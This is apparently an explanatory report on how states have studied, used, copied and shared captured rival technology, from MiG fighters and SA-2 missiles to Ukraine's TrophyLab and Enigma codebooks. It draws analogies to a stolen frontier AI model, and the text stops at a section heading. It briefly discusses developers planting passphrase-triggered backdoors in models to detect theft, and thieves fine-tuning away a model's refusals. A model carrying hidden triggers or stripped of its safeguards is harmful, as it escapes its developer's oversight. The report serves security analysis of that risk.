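# What states have done with captured enemy technology, and what it suggests about a stolen AI model

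## What a captor can do with a rival's technology

A state that acquires a rival's fighter aircraft, cipher machine or artificial intelligence (AI) model can study it, use it, copy it, pass it to others, give it back or destroy it. States have often faced this choice. They have taken enemy equipment on battlefields, received it from defecting pilots, raised it from the seabed, bought it through intermediaries and stolen it. In this report, the captor is the state that ends up with the technology, however it got it, and the owner is the state or company that lost control of it.

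The theft of AI models by states has recently become a pressing concern. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on the defences of two leading American AI developers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale that RAND (2024), an American research organisation, drew up for protecting AI models from theft. Level three keeps out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that the assessors had no access to its internal systems, though its own August risk report had put state attackers with novel methods outside the scope of its safeguards. Experts from industry, government and civil society consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026)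 ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance. These sources deal with preventing theft. Other technologies offer a long record to consult on what a rival would do with a stolen model.

### The possible responses

The most common response in the American archives is to study captured equipment in order to defeat it, which the US government calls foreign materiel exploitation. In July 1951, during the Korean War, a Soviet-built MiG-15 fighter crashed off the west coast of North Korea. American, British and South Korean forces salvaged almost the whole aircraft and shipped it to an Air Force intelligence centre in Ohio, according to the National Security Archive's *From Captured MiGs to Space “Junk”* (2018), a collection of declassified US records. This kind of study gives the captor performance figures and ideas for countermeasures. Analysts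 can also learn about the owner's industry. *Aliens Or Not, Secret Crash Retrieval Programs Are A Very Real Thing*, published by The War Zone, describes how a Libyan MiG-23 that crashed in Italy led American analysts to conclude that they had underestimated how many MiG-23s the Soviet Union was building.

A captor can also use the equipment as it is. French forces in Chad salvaged aircraft and other equipment for their own use after a war with Libya, and the US Air Force flew captured MiGs as practice opponents. Copying requires more, because the captor has to manufacture the equipment. The Soviet Atoll missile, which many North Vietnamese fighters carried, was a copy of the American Sidewinder.

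A captor can share or trade captured technology, from giving away hardware to selling test results. After Israel seized large quantities of Soviet arms in the Six-Day War of 1967, American officials negotiated for access in stages. Israel first showed them lower-priority items, later let them examine parts of the SA-2 anti-aircraft missile system, and for a time resisted letting those parts leave the country. Captured arms can also go to third parties. The CIA sought weapons that Israel had taken in Lebanon in 1982 so it could pass them to insurgents. The remaining options are to return the equipment or destroy it so that nobody can use it.

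A captor often does several of these things in sequence. In 1976 a Soviet pilot defected to Japan in a MiG-25 interceptor, and Moscow demanded the aircraft back at once. Japan agreed to return it, but only after Japanese and American teams had finished examining it. America's allies then asked for the findings, and the Defense Intelligence Agency drew up recommendations on which data should go to which country. A captor that studies equipment first, without damaging it, can still choose any of the other options afterwards, whereas returning or destroying it rules out most of them.

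### Routes of acquisition

The most familiar way to get a rival's technology is to capture it in battle, which the war in Ukraine has made common again. Defectors bring equipment with them. In 1953 a North Korean pilot, No Kum Sok, delivered the first complete, flyable MiG-15 to the Americans. He said he had not heard of the $100,000 reward on offer. Salvage teams raise wrecks from the sea. Some equipment ends up out of its owner's reach by accident, like the Soviet Yak-28 interceptor that crashed in West Berlin in 1966 and was recovered by British forces. Governments also buy through fronts, and one American plan was to secretly acquire a Soviet Mi-8 helicopter for $643,000. Sometimes a whole country changes sides. The Soviet Union had armed Ghana and Somalia, and Americans later examined the equipment in both countries.

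How a captor acquires an item affects what it may do with it openly, because the route largely determines whether the owner knows who has the item and whether the captor has an accepted claim to keep it. A belligerent that captures a tank in battle can repaint it and drive it, since the law of armed conflict allows it to keep enemy state property as war booty. A peacetime defection is more awkward. When a Polish MiG-15 landed on the Danish island of Bornholm in March 1953, the Danish government forbade test flights and set a deadline for the examination. British and American specialists took part in the work, but Denmark insisted on what a CIA bulletin, quoted by The War Zone, called a "Danish facade". Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, space debris belongs to the launching state, which is entitled to have it back. Nepal let an American team take home one fragment of unidentified debris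 only on the promise that it would be returned without noticeable damage.

A state that secretly buys or steals a rival's technology has no claim to it that it could defend in public, but the owner may not know about the loss. An owner who finds out can change the equipment or the way its forces use it, so the captor has a reason to study the technology quietly and avoid any use the owner might notice.

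Exfiltration, the copying of data out of its owner's systems without permission, belongs in this last group. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay labelled as hastily written, Banerjee describes how visible use of a stolen model could expose the thief. A developer can train a backdoor into its model, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger such as a secret passphrase. If another state then published the model or sold access to it, the developer could enter the passphrase and check whether the model was its own. Banerjee thinks states would be unlikely to publish a stolen American model because being known to have taken it would harm them diplomatically. The argument is weaker for a model that a government runs only on its own closed networks, where the developer cannot enter the passphrase.

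### Model weights, training and inference

The models behind chatbots and AI agents are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance when it makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then use further training, called fine-tuning, to change how the model behaves, for instance so that it reasons better or refuses dangerous requests. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

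A frontier model is among the most capable built so far. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of such a model took up terabytes of storage, which would fit on a few ordinary hard disks. The weights are only one of the things needed to build and run a model.

| Component | What it is | Does a captor need it to run the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Yes |
| Architecture | The structure of the network, set before training begins | Yes, though the weights may give it away |
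| Inference compute | The chips and power for running the model | Yes |
| Training code | The software that carried out the training | No |
| Training data | The text, images and other examples | No |
| Algorithmic insights | The techniques and design know-how behind the model | No, but they help in building a better one |

Weights reveal little about the last three rows. They are attractive to a thief because the owner has already paid for everything in those rows. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to run a model. At half a cent, the money spent on training Gemini Ultra would have bought about 40 trillion tokens. These prices are more than two years old, and the comparison somewhat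 overstates the thief's advantage because newer models work through long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which takes more computing power at the time of use.

A captor would also need software that the weights do not include. A product such as ChatGPT combines models with a chat interface, filters and web access, and an AI agent needs further software that lets the model use tools and keep track of a task. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who worked on the RAND study, said that the remaining requirements, including some skill in machine learning, were small compared with the effort of producing the weights. That seems right for getting a model to run at all, but running it for a whole government or army is harder because more users require more chips.

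A developer can get part of the same result more cheaply through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. This copies some of the other model's abilities without access to its weights.

### How copied weights differ from a captured object

When No Kum Sok defected with his MiG-15, North Korea lost a fighter, but a state that copies a rival's model weights leaves the owner with the model. The owner can keep selling and training it, so the stolen copy starts going out of date on the day of the theft. The theft may narrow the gap between the two sides, but it does not disarm the owner.

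The owner may also fail to notice the theft, since copying a file, unlike taking an aircraft, leaves the original in place. The best-known example is the SolarWinds intrusion, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders hid a backdoor in routine software updates and chose more than 200 organisations to exploit, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. Nevo estimated that they had undetected access for about 14 months, and outsiders still do not know everything they took.

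The owner of a stolen model also cannot regain exclusive possession of it. When Japan returned the MiG-25, it kept whatever its engineers had written down but no longer had the aircraft. A government that returned stolen weights could keep a copy, and nobody could verify a promise to delete every copy. The same problem arises with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such releases as irreversible, since a hosting site can take the file down but cannot delete the copies that people have already made.

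A captor can copy a stolen model's weights for almost nothing, without manufacturing anything. This is probably the largest difference from the historical cases. An American general complained in 1944 that nearly every captured enemy aircraft arrived with something missing or broken, and that his engineers usually had to make the repair parts themselves. They would have needed a factory to field a hundred more. Weights do not wear out, and every copy is as good as the original. The captor is limited instead by its supply of chips. If it has few, it can run only a few copies of the model, or run it slowly, however many times it duplicates the file.

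Weights are also easier to change than most equipment. The legal scholar Samuel White, in the Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026), contrasts a captured tank, which remains recognisably the same tank after repairs, with a captured model, which the captor can retrain on its own data and build into quite different weapons. The captor can fine-tune away the refusals that the developer trained in, and the developer can no longer monitor users. White is writing about military AI taken in war, and cautions that a drone shot down on the battlefield may carry only a fraction of the software that made it effective, with the rest on distant servers. A thief who broke into those servers could get far more of that software than a soldier who recovered the drone.

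These differences change a captor's options. Using a model is nearly the same act as copying it, whereas for a missile the two are years apart. A captor that returns or destroys a stolen model can only promise that it has kept no copy. Sharing the model is easy but hard to limit, because an ally that receives the weights can pass them on. A cautious captor could keep the weights and let the ally send questions to the model, much as the Americans could share findings on the MiG-25 country by country without sharing the aircraft.

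### How cases become known

Secrecy has limited almost everything known about captured technology. The National Security Archive notes that nearly all the American documents on the subject stayed classified for decades, and that major gaps remain. It reports that in one two-year period of the 1950s, the CIA office that acquired Soviet goods obtained 1,815 items and the armed services another 2,398. Analysts examined 922 of the CIA's items, about half. No available document identifies any of them. Many were presumably mundane, since the CIA office also collected consumer goods and scientific samples, but the few dozen famous aircraft and missiles are still a small and unusual selection from thousands of acquisitions.

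The best-known cases are those that somebody had a reason to publicise. Israel gave the number 007 to the MiG-21 that an Iraqi pilot brought over in 1966, and the actor Sean Connery was able to see it the following year. In contrast, a classified memo recorded that the SA-2 radar vans Israel captured in 1967 were too badly damaged to be useful to American analysts. An agency has little to gain by announcing that it spent money on a wreck and learned nothing. Secrecy also hides successes, especially those that still work because the technology's owner has not found out. The record is therefore biased in both directions, and no simple discount corrects for it. The known cases are good evidence that a response is possible and of how it unfolded, but poor evidence of how often captors chose it or benefited from it.

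The public record is even thinner for AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of a model's weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. RAND counted one earlier leak of a model that was then among the most capable, and possibly a second, but those leaks became known because the weights spread in public. A state that stole a model and kept it to itself would not expose the theft in this way.

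This problem affects each kind of evidence differently. Intelligence archives show what captors learned and how quickly, but only in the files that governments, mainly the American one, have chosen to release. Engineering histories trace a copy from sample to production line, and tend to cover projects that ended in a working machine. Diplomatic records are fullest where the owner knew of the loss and complained. Statistical studies can estimate how much taken technology helped across many cases, and theories can suggest why, but neither reveals much about any single weapon. On AI, there are observations of what companies and governments have done with rivals' models, and experiments that measure what a set of weights lets its holder do. Only war games, forecasts and argument deal directly with a government that holds a rival's stolen frontier model, and they record what people expect such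 a government to do.

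## Intelligence archives on aircraft and missiles studied to defeat them

The United States made studying rivals' equipment a permanent government function, and its declassified files are the fullest record of what a captor learns that way. In July 1950 the CIA created a Soviet Material Staff, or Sovmat, to acquire and analyse Soviet goods. The armed services objected to the agency handling anything except consumer goods, and according to the National Security Archive this dispute left the first coordinating committee ineffective. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a new body in 1951, and the friction soon faded. Sovmat stayed small. It asked other CIA offices or the military to obtain an item, then found a government laboratory or a contractor to examine it.

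The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), created in 1961, added a ranked list of the exact items the military wanted. It then sent collection requests to the services and the CIA, and assigned each item to one service for analysis. Soviet chemical agents, which republican forces had used in Yemen's civil war, ranked high on the list. The DIA also asked the Secretary of Defense for $100,000 to acquire a Soviet Minsk-2 computer through Sovmat.

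By the 1980s the practice had its own regulations. The U.S. Army's *Army Foreign Material Exploitation Program* (1987) lists four purposes: gathering intelligence on foreign weapons, finding design ideas that American developers could adopt, testing American systems against real enemy equipment, and developing simulators that imitate foreign systems. Equipment had to keep working to be used in such tests, which helps explain why the rules were so protective. Nobody could destroy an item in testing unless its plan allowed this or the programme's manager agreed in writing. If an item arrived without a plan, staff could look at it, photograph it and take measurements that did no damage. Army units had to state each year what they wanted, which American project it would help and what they expected to gain. The final plan for each item had to leave out where the item came from.

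Analysts examined only about half of the 1,815 items that Sovmat acquired in two years of the 1950s, and private facilities handled slightly more of them than government ones did. In fiscal year 1960 Sovmat acquired 423 items and published 98 intelligence reports, while the armed services acquired another 1,232 items. One report can cover several items, and some of the unexamined goods may have been duplicates or not worth the trouble, so these figures do not prove that there was a backlog. But officials at the time did think analysis was too slow. In a draft reply to President Kennedy's intelligence advisers, who had reported in October 1961, they acknowledged that the government needed both more items and faster analysis of many of them. The government also lacked translators for openly available Soviet scientific literature.

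Expertise still appears to be scarce. *Acquire, Assess, Exploit*, an Air Force magazine article by Shapiro, describes an exploitation squadron of 87 people in which most specialties have only one expert. A state with stolen model weights would have less of a wait, since every laboratory could have its own copy, but it would still need people who knew what to look for.

### HAVE DOUGHNUT

The National Archives' *Throw a Nickel on the Grass and Have a Doughnut* gives the most detailed account of a single captured aircraft, the MiG-21 that Captain Munir Redfa of the Iraqi air force flew to Israel on 16 August 1966. Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, recruited him with an offer of $1 million, citizenship and a job, and he insisted that Israel also smuggle his family out of Iraq. Two Jordanian fighters intercepted him on the way but let him continue. When Jordan asked Syria about the aircraft,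 the Syrians said it was one of theirs on a training flight.

Israel tested the MiG first, flying it against its own pilots and working out tactics for them. In May 1967 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, began to argue that the United States should test it too. Israel lent the aircraft from 23 January to 8 April 1968, and the Americans took it to Groom Lake in Nevada, better known as Area 51. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division ran the project, code-named HAVE DOUGHNUT, with Air Force and Navy pilots. They made 102 flights on 40 days, totalling 77 hours, according to a declassified summary reproduced by Aviation Archives (2018).

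The testers first flew the MiG and an American fighter side by side at the same height and speed. Both pilots opened their throttles at the same moment, and observers recorded which aircraft pulled ahead. They compared steep climbs in the same way. They then flew mock combat, first one against one in a set sequence of manoeuvres, then with the MiG facing two or four opponents. Technicians had fitted the MiG with American instruments and a camera that looked over the pilot's shoulder. The MiG was very reliable. It could fly three times in a day with half an hour between flights, and over the whole loan it needed little more than tyres, brakes, an oil filter and three small electrical repairs.

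The pilots admired the aircraft, which was small and hard to see and could out-turn almost everything they flew against it. The Foreign Technology Division's *Have Doughnut-Tactical* (1969) also lists the aircraft's weaknesses and tactics for exploiting them.

| Weakness of the MiG-21 | Advice to American crews |
|---|---|
| Below 15,000 feet it shook so badly above 595 knots (about 1,100 km/h) that it was useless as a weapon | Fight low and fast, and escape by accelerating past that speed |
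| The seat, canopy and fuselage hid a 50-degree cone behind the pilot | Manoeuvre towards the blind cone before attacking |
| It lost speed quickly in hard turns | Keep speed up and avoid long turning fights |
| Chaff (strips that reflect radar) and jamming could confuse its ranging radar | Drop chaff, though the MiG's pilot could still judge distance by eye |

The MiG-21's gun carried only 60 rounds, and its sight could not follow a target in turns of more than three times the force of gravity. The advice to American crews depended on which aircraft they flew. An F-4 Phantom could beat a MiG-21 by climbing and diving at low altitude. The crew of an F-105, a fighter-bomber, should attack only if they already had an advantage from behind. An F-111 crew should avoid a manoeuvring fight, and a B-66 needed an escort wherever MiGs were a serious threat.

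The tests mostly confirmed what the Americans already believed. The Foreign Technology Division found "basic agreement" between its published estimates and the test results, and confirmed the tactics that pilots were already using. Analysts had somewhat overrated the MiG, which turned slightly less tightly at subsonic speeds than American charts had indicated and performed less well in vertical manoeuvres. Their estimates were similarly close for the MiG-15 that a North Korean pilot delivered in 1953. The Air Force intelligence centre's historian, quoted by Shapiro, says that 11 test flights showed the earlier assessment to be "98 percent correct". It is unclear what that percentage counts, and the historian was praising his own institution. Still, both cases suggest that a working sample mostly confirms the estimates of a well-informed captor. Confirmation is useful because it gives commanders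 more reason to trust estimates of weapons that nobody has captured.

The testers thought the loan had been worth far more than that. They wrote that publications and intelligence reports "could never substitute for the knowledge gained through this test". They had a reason to be enthusiastic, because they were also asking for authority to obtain more foreign aircraft. But a performance chart could hardly have taught them everything they learned from sitting in the cockpit, such as how much the seat blocked the view.

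The test was limited because it used a single aircraft, Redfa's, which was an early model. Some of the weaknesses may not have applied to later versions, and by the report's inventory, the early C and E models made up only 417 of the 1,793 MiG-21s in national air forces.

### From testing to training

Israel also supplied two MiG-17s, an older and slower fighter that was still dangerous over Vietnam. The first, called HAVE DRILL, began flying at Groom Lake on 17 February 1969. It flew 172 sorties over 55 days, according to Richelson (2013), who edited a collection of declassified documents on Area 51. The second, HAVE FERRY, served as a backup from 9 April and flew 52 sorties over 20 days. The Americans flew more than twice as many sorties with the two MiG-17s as they had with the single MiG-21.

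In these tests a small group of pilots gained first-hand experience, while other crews relied on secret reports and briefings. CONSTANT PEG, a later programme that used MiGs from various sources, let crews who might have to fight these aircraft train against them. In the 1970s the Air Force moved the work to Tonopah, about 70 miles from Area 51. Woodford (2020), in *My fight with secret MiGs*, describes flying against the programme's MiGs as an F-15 pilot, and recalls that merely admitting to it could once have led to serious trouble. Richelson's collection counts the sorties in the earlier tests but gives no totals of sorties or crews for CONSTANT PEG.

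A programme like this makes fuller use of captured equipment than a report does, but it puts the secret at greater risk because every visiting crew learns that the captor has the aircraft. The Air Force accepted that risk and tried to limit it by swearing the crews to secrecy.

The Americans did much the same with radars. In November 1970 a project called HAVE GLIB began to assemble Soviet radars and replicas near Groom Lake, arranged like a Soviet air defence complex. They were used for the kinds of testing and simulation that the Army regulation later described.

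The most striking case of a borrowed design idea in Richelson's collection came from published research rather than captured equipment. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a mathematical method for calculating how objects with sharp edges scatter radio waves. The Soviet air force neither classified the work nor used it. The Foreign Technology Division translated it in 1971, and a mathematician at Lockheed saw that it could be used to calculate how strongly an aircraft would show up on radar. That insight led to Lockheed's F-117 stealth aircraft. The idea was useful to Lockheed because the company had people who could recognise it and a project that needed it.

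### The SA-2 missile and Project MEXPO

The SA-2 was a Soviet surface-to-air missile that threatened American aircraft over North Vietnam. A ground radar, which NATO called Fan Song, tracked the target and guided the missile towards it. An air force that knows the radar's signals can build receivers to warn its pilots and transmitters to jam it, so information about the radar may be more useful than the missile itself.

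The Americans did not yet have any parts of the SA-2 when the CIA published its first account of the missile, so the account apparently relied on other sources. The agency then obtained manuals and other information and passed them to the Defense Department. Countermeasures that drew on this material reduced aircraft losses over North Vietnam. The National Interest quotes a memo in which Joseph Carroll, the DIA's director, told the CIA that "a part of this success" was due to what it had supplied. Carroll did not say how large a part, and he had reason to be gracious because he wanted the CIA to find more. New equipment and tactics must also have contributed. Even so, the memo is good evidence that partial knowledge contributed to effective countermeasures before the United States had a complete SA-2 to study. The agency later acquired guidance antennas from the missile and kept a list of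 the major components it still needed.

Similarly, a government may not need the weights of a rival's AI model to counter it. If the owner sells access, the government can look for weaknesses by questioning the model, as some governments already do with foreign models. With the weights, it could study the model more closely, including behaviour that the owner's filters hide from customers.

The Six-Day War of June 1967 seemed to offer the rest of the SA-2, along with a great deal of other Soviet equipment that Israel had taken from Arab armies. The Pentagon wanted it badly. The CIA negotiated with Israel, the DIA coordinated the military's plans, and the undertaking became Project MEXPO. It had three phases:

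- Phase A: joint Israeli and American teams would examine the equipment in Israel.
- Phase B: joint teams would study certain items in the United States.
- Phase C: Israel would give or sell some of the material to the United States.

Israel opened access in stages, and in September 1967 the Air Force complained in a memo of its "marked hesitancy". American specialists eventually gained access to all the captured equipment. The teams finished Phase A for many items and expected to finish the rest in 1968, but Phases B and C still had no dates. Israel was keeping the SA-2 parts for the time being and the radar vans could not be studied, so the Pentagon still lacked what it most wanted, a complete system or its main electronics to test in the United States.

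According to the American files, Israel did eventually share what it had captured, but at its own pace and on terms it negotiated. Popular accounts leave out most of this. *Israel saved many American lives in Vietnam*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes Israel as "more than happy to share" what it had captured. Israel had a practical reason to keep some of the equipment. JTA's *Israel Army Puts Captured Soviet-made Armaments into Operational Use* reports that its army was using captured weapons and stockpiling spare parts.

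Israel could also bargain with access to captured equipment. The National Archives describes the loan of the MiG-21 as part of an exchange in which Israel began to receive F-4 Phantoms, which Washington had been reluctant to sell. The loan is unlikely to have been the only reason for such an important arms sale, but the Americans wanted access to the aircraft while they were fighting MiG-21s in Vietnam. Israel tried a similar trade with Britain, offering access to captured Soviet equipment in return for closer cooperation on weapons development and arms sales. The British government turned down the larger deal and kept to limited, discreet exchanges.

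The Americans depended on Israel because only Israel held the equipment, and Israel could grant access item by item. A state that let allies query a stolen model but kept the weights to itself would have the same kind of bargaining power.

### Did captured aircraft improve combat results?

Israel's record is weaker evidence than it looks that studying captured aircraft helped to defeat them. Time's *The Soviet Squadron* reported that Israeli forces had brought down 60 Egyptian aircraft since the 1967 war, for a claimed loss of eight on that front. It suggested that one reason might be a small squadron of captured aircraft, three MiG-17s and one MiG-21. But the loss figure was Israel's own, and Israeli pilots differed from Egyptian ones in much more than their knowledge of the MiG. The American pilots in the HAVE DOUGHNUT film concluded, from intelligence reports and combat elsewhere, that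 a MiG's performance depended heavily on who was flying it, and that many pilots did not use its full capability.

The Americans had worked out most of their air combat tactics before they had a captured MiG to test them against. The USAF Fighter Weapons School's *Air Combat Tactics Evaluation* describes a trial in April and May 1965 in which the Air Force tried out tactics using only American aircraft, from the old F-86 to the new F-4. Three years later, the HAVE DOUGHNUT tests of a captured MiG confirmed the tactics in the Air Force's manual, which may have given crews more confidence in them.

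The Air Force and the Navy make a useful comparison because both flew a captured MiG-21 in 1968. American bombing of North Vietnam stopped that November, and air combat was rare until 1972. When it resumed, the Navy shot down far more aircraft for each one it lost than it had before the halt, while the Air Force's ratio hardly improved. This suggests that test results from the captured MiG were not enough on their own. The Navy had also changed its training more than the Air Force had. In 1969 it opened its Fighter Weapons School, known as Topgun, where selected crews practised against aircraft unlike their own and then went back to teach their squadrons.

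Training therefore seems the better explanation for the Navy's improvement, but the captured aircraft probably contributed. The HAVE DOUGHNUT results were so secret that the Navy struggled to get them to combat pilots, which was one reason for creating the school. The services also used different missiles and often flew in different areas, so comparing their results cannot establish the size of either effect.

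HAVE DOUGHNUT also made it easier to train without MiGs. After a few weeks with one captured MiG-21, the testers found that the American F-5 could closely imitate it up to 1.2 times the speed of sound. They recommended using the F-5 as the opponent in practice fights and urged the Air Force to make realistic air combat a required part of training. The Air Force could train against as many F-5s as it had.

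### Ukraine's TrophyLab

Ukraine has recently given far more partners access to its captured weapons than Israel did. Höller (2026), in *Ukraine launches ‘TrophyLab’ platform to share captured Russian weapons with allies*, reported that in June the defence ministry had put online a catalogue of more than 115 items, including a Kinzhal hypersonic missile and a T-90M tank. Vetted users can read component analyses, schematics and more than 225 studies by Ukrainian laboratories and intelligence agencies. Eligible users include foreign defence ministries, research institutions and companies from partner countries. Ukraine had long shared such findings informally with selected partners.

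Approved users can also ask for the hardware. The law firm Kinstellar (2026) describes the terms. An applicant proposes a study, which both the platform's administrator and whoever holds the item must approve. The applicant then receives the item, either on loan or for destructive research. The applicant must submit the results to Ukraine within 10 business days of finishing the study or returning the item, or risk losing access. The platform publishes the results only if the applicant agrees, so a company can keep its findings from competitors.

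A 2026 government resolution also changed Ukraine's export rules to let authorised state bodies send captured equipment abroad for defence research under existing treaties without separate cabinet approval, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine's *Captured Weapons Transfer and Export Regulations in Ukraine*. Ukraine thus has a standing procedure for joint study outside the country that holds the equipment, whereas MEXPO's Phase B, which involved the same kind of study, had depended on negotiations with Israel.

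Demand for access has been high. Chapple's *Trophylab* reported in October 2026 that the platform had granted access to 376 foreign companies and agencies, and that its stock included North Korean equipment. Five days later, *Nearly 400 foreign companies apply for access to Ukraine's database* (The Ukrainian Tribune, 2026) reported that a similar number of foreign companies had applied, out of more than 650 applications in total. Either the ministry had approved nearly every foreign applicant or one of the two outlets had confused applications with approvals. Neither number measures what partners have done with the access, and armed forces rarely announce that they have found a way to jam a particular missile.

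Ukraine can advertise its collection because Russia already knows that it loses weapons on the battlefield, but a secret thief of model weights would reveal the theft by advertising it. Ukraine also needs its partners' laboratories and factories more than it needs exclusive knowledge of Russian weapons. This is probably why it asks them for research results, whereas Israel sought aircraft and arms cooperation.

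## Records of captured cipher machines and the K-129 submarine

Russia cannot quickly replace a whole type of missile after Ukraine captures one, but a navy that learns it has lost a codebook can issue a new one. The captor can then use the old codebook only to read messages it has already recorded. The value of captured cipher material therefore depends on what the owner knows and how it reacts. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States took such material from several German submarines, or U-boats, and hid the captures from Germany.

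### How an Enigma machine worked

Enigma was the electrical cipher machine that the German armed forces used for much of their radio traffic. It looked like a typewriter with a panel of lamps. Enciphering one letter took five steps:

1. The operator pressed a key, which turned the right-hand rotor (a wired wheel) by one position. From time to time this also moved the other rotors.
2. Current ran from the key through a plugboard, where cables swapped pairs of letters.
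3. It then passed through three rotors in turn. The wiring inside each one replaced the letter with another.
4. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors by a different path, and then through the plugboard again.
5. A lamp lit up to show the enciphered letter, which the operator wrote down.

Because the rotors kept moving, pressing the same key twice usually gave two different letters. The circuit also worked in reverse, so a receiver who set up a machine the same way could type in the cipher text and read the original message from the lamps.

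To set up the machine, an operator chose the rotors and their order, adjusted a ring on each, plugged in the cables and turned the rotors to a starting position. The army's three-rotor machine allowed about 159 million million million combinations. Operators took most of the settings from secret printed lists and usually changed them every day. Naval operators also used separate tables to disguise each message's starting position. A captor with a machine but no current lists or tables still had to find the right combination.

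Britain learned how Enigma worked without capturing a machine. Polish mathematicians had worked out the army machine's wiring in 1932, and in the summer of 1939 they gave Britain and France replicas. Codebreakers at Britain's Bletchley Park could find a day's settings if they correctly guessed a stretch of the original text, called a crib. Electromechanical machines called bombes then tested which rotor positions could have turned the crib into the cipher text. Captured codebooks were valuable partly because they made cribs easier to guess.

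### U-110 and U-559

On 9 May 1941 British escorts forced U-110 to the surface in the North Atlantic. Its crew abandoned ship without destroying their secret papers, apparently because they expected it to sink. A boarding party from the destroyer HMS Bulldog spent hours emptying the submarine. They took an Enigma machine, settings for officer-only messages, and the book that U-boats used to shorten routine signals. The British had hurried the survivors below deck, so none of them could report the boarding. U-110 sank under tow the next day, which made the secret easier to keep.

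It is hard to separate U-110's contribution from that of two German weather ships the Royal Navy captured in the same weeks, which supplied the German navy's daily cipher settings for June and July. With all this material, Bletchley Park read naval messages quickly through the summer and learned enough about their routine phrases to keep reading them after the captured settings ran out.

That success against the Atlantic U-boats ended on 1 February 1942, when they adopted a machine with a fourth rotor. Germany had also just replaced the book that U-boats used to shorten weather reports, which had been a main source of cribs. Bletchley Park had already worked out the new rotor's wiring from an operator's mistake, but its bombes could not test four-rotor settings fast enough. For more than ten months, Bletchley Park could read almost none of the Atlantic U-boats' traffic.

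On 30 October 1942 British destroyers forced U-559 to the surface in the eastern Mediterranean. Three men from HMS Petard got the new weather book and the current short-signal book out of the submarine, and two of them, Tony Fasson and Colin Grazier, drowned when it sank. The men did not recover the Enigma machine, but the codebreakers did not need it. U-boats sent their weather reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, which made the machine behave like the old three-rotor model. With cribs from the weather book, the existing bombes could find the settings. To read ordinary messages from the same day, the codebreakers then only had to try the 26 positions of the fourth rotor. They began reading the U-boat traffic again on 13 December.

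### Acting on decrypts without exposing them

Every convoy that steered around a waiting group of U-boats gave German commanders another reason to suspect their cipher. The Allies showed decrypts to few people and usually forbade commanders to act on one unless Germany could explain the result another way. In the Mediterranean, British aircraft flew over supply ships that the codebreakers had already located, so that the ships' crews would see the aircraft and blame air reconnaissance for the attack that followed.

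Cover stories did not always work as planned. In June 1941 the Royal Navy used decrypts to hunt German supply ships in the Atlantic, and the Admiralty decided to spare two of them, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, to make the losses look less suspicious. British warships came across both by chance, and Germany lost them too. German investigators considered whether the enemy was reading Enigma and decided it was not. They reached the same conclusion after later scares, which they blamed on spies, radar and direction finding, and this overconfidence helped the British keep their secret.

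Suppose that acting on a decrypt brings a gain *g* but adds a probability *p* that the owner will change its cipher, and that continuing to read the cipher is worth *V*. Acting is worthwhile if *g* is greater than *p* × *V*. If future decrypts would save 100 ships and an attack carries a 2 per cent risk of exposure, the attack has to be worth more than two ships. A reconnaissance flight lowers *p*, so a smaller gain can justify the attack. No Allied commander had figures this precise, and allies could disagree about them. In 1943 the US Navy used decrypts to attack the submarines that refuelled other U-boats at sea, while the Admiralty worried that so many losses at secret meeting points would reveal the source.

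Capturing a whole submarine raised *p* sharply. On 4 June 1944, two days before the Normandy landings, an American task group under Captain Daniel Gallery captured U-505 off West Africa and towed it to Bermuda with its Enigma machines and current codebooks. The Allies were already reading U-boat traffic, and if Germany had learned of the capture, it might have changed its ciphers just as the invasion began. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, is said to have considered court-martialling Gallery. The Navy swore about 3,000 sailors to secrecy and held the 58 surviving crewmen apart from other prisoners at a camp in Louisiana. Contrary to the Geneva Convention, it kept the Red Cross away from them and stopped their letters home, so their families believed they were dead.

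The United States announced the capture of U-505 after Germany surrendered, and the submarine later became a museum exhibit in Chicago. The codebreaking stayed secret until the 1970s. Displaying the submarine revealed little about the codebreaking methods, which the Allies could still use against other countries' ciphers. A state secretly running a stolen AI model would face a similar trade-off between publicity and secrecy, although the model's original owner could not make the copy useless by changing a setting.

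### Did Britain pass on machines it could read?

A popular story holds that Britain collected Enigma machines after the war and gave or sold them to other governments, often newly independent ones, while keeping secret that it could read Enigma messages. If the story is true, Britain would have benefited from captured technology by sharing it. Accounts usually lack a dated document, a number of machines or a list of recipients.

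The motive is plausible. Britain kept its wartime success against Enigma largely secret until 1974, and a government that believed the machine was secure might well have accepted one. But Britain had other reasons for secrecy, such as protecting methods that worked on similar machines. After the war, Norway's security police did use Enigmas that German forces had left behind, with rewired rotors, but this does not show that Britain supplied the machines as a trap.

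The best support for the story is the case of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. According to an internal CIA history that journalists reported on in 2020, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the firm in 1970 and profited from selling governments machines whose messages they could read. This shows that Western agencies were willing to do such a thing, but the claim that Britain had done it with Enigma remains unproven.

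### USS Pueblo and the Walker spy ring

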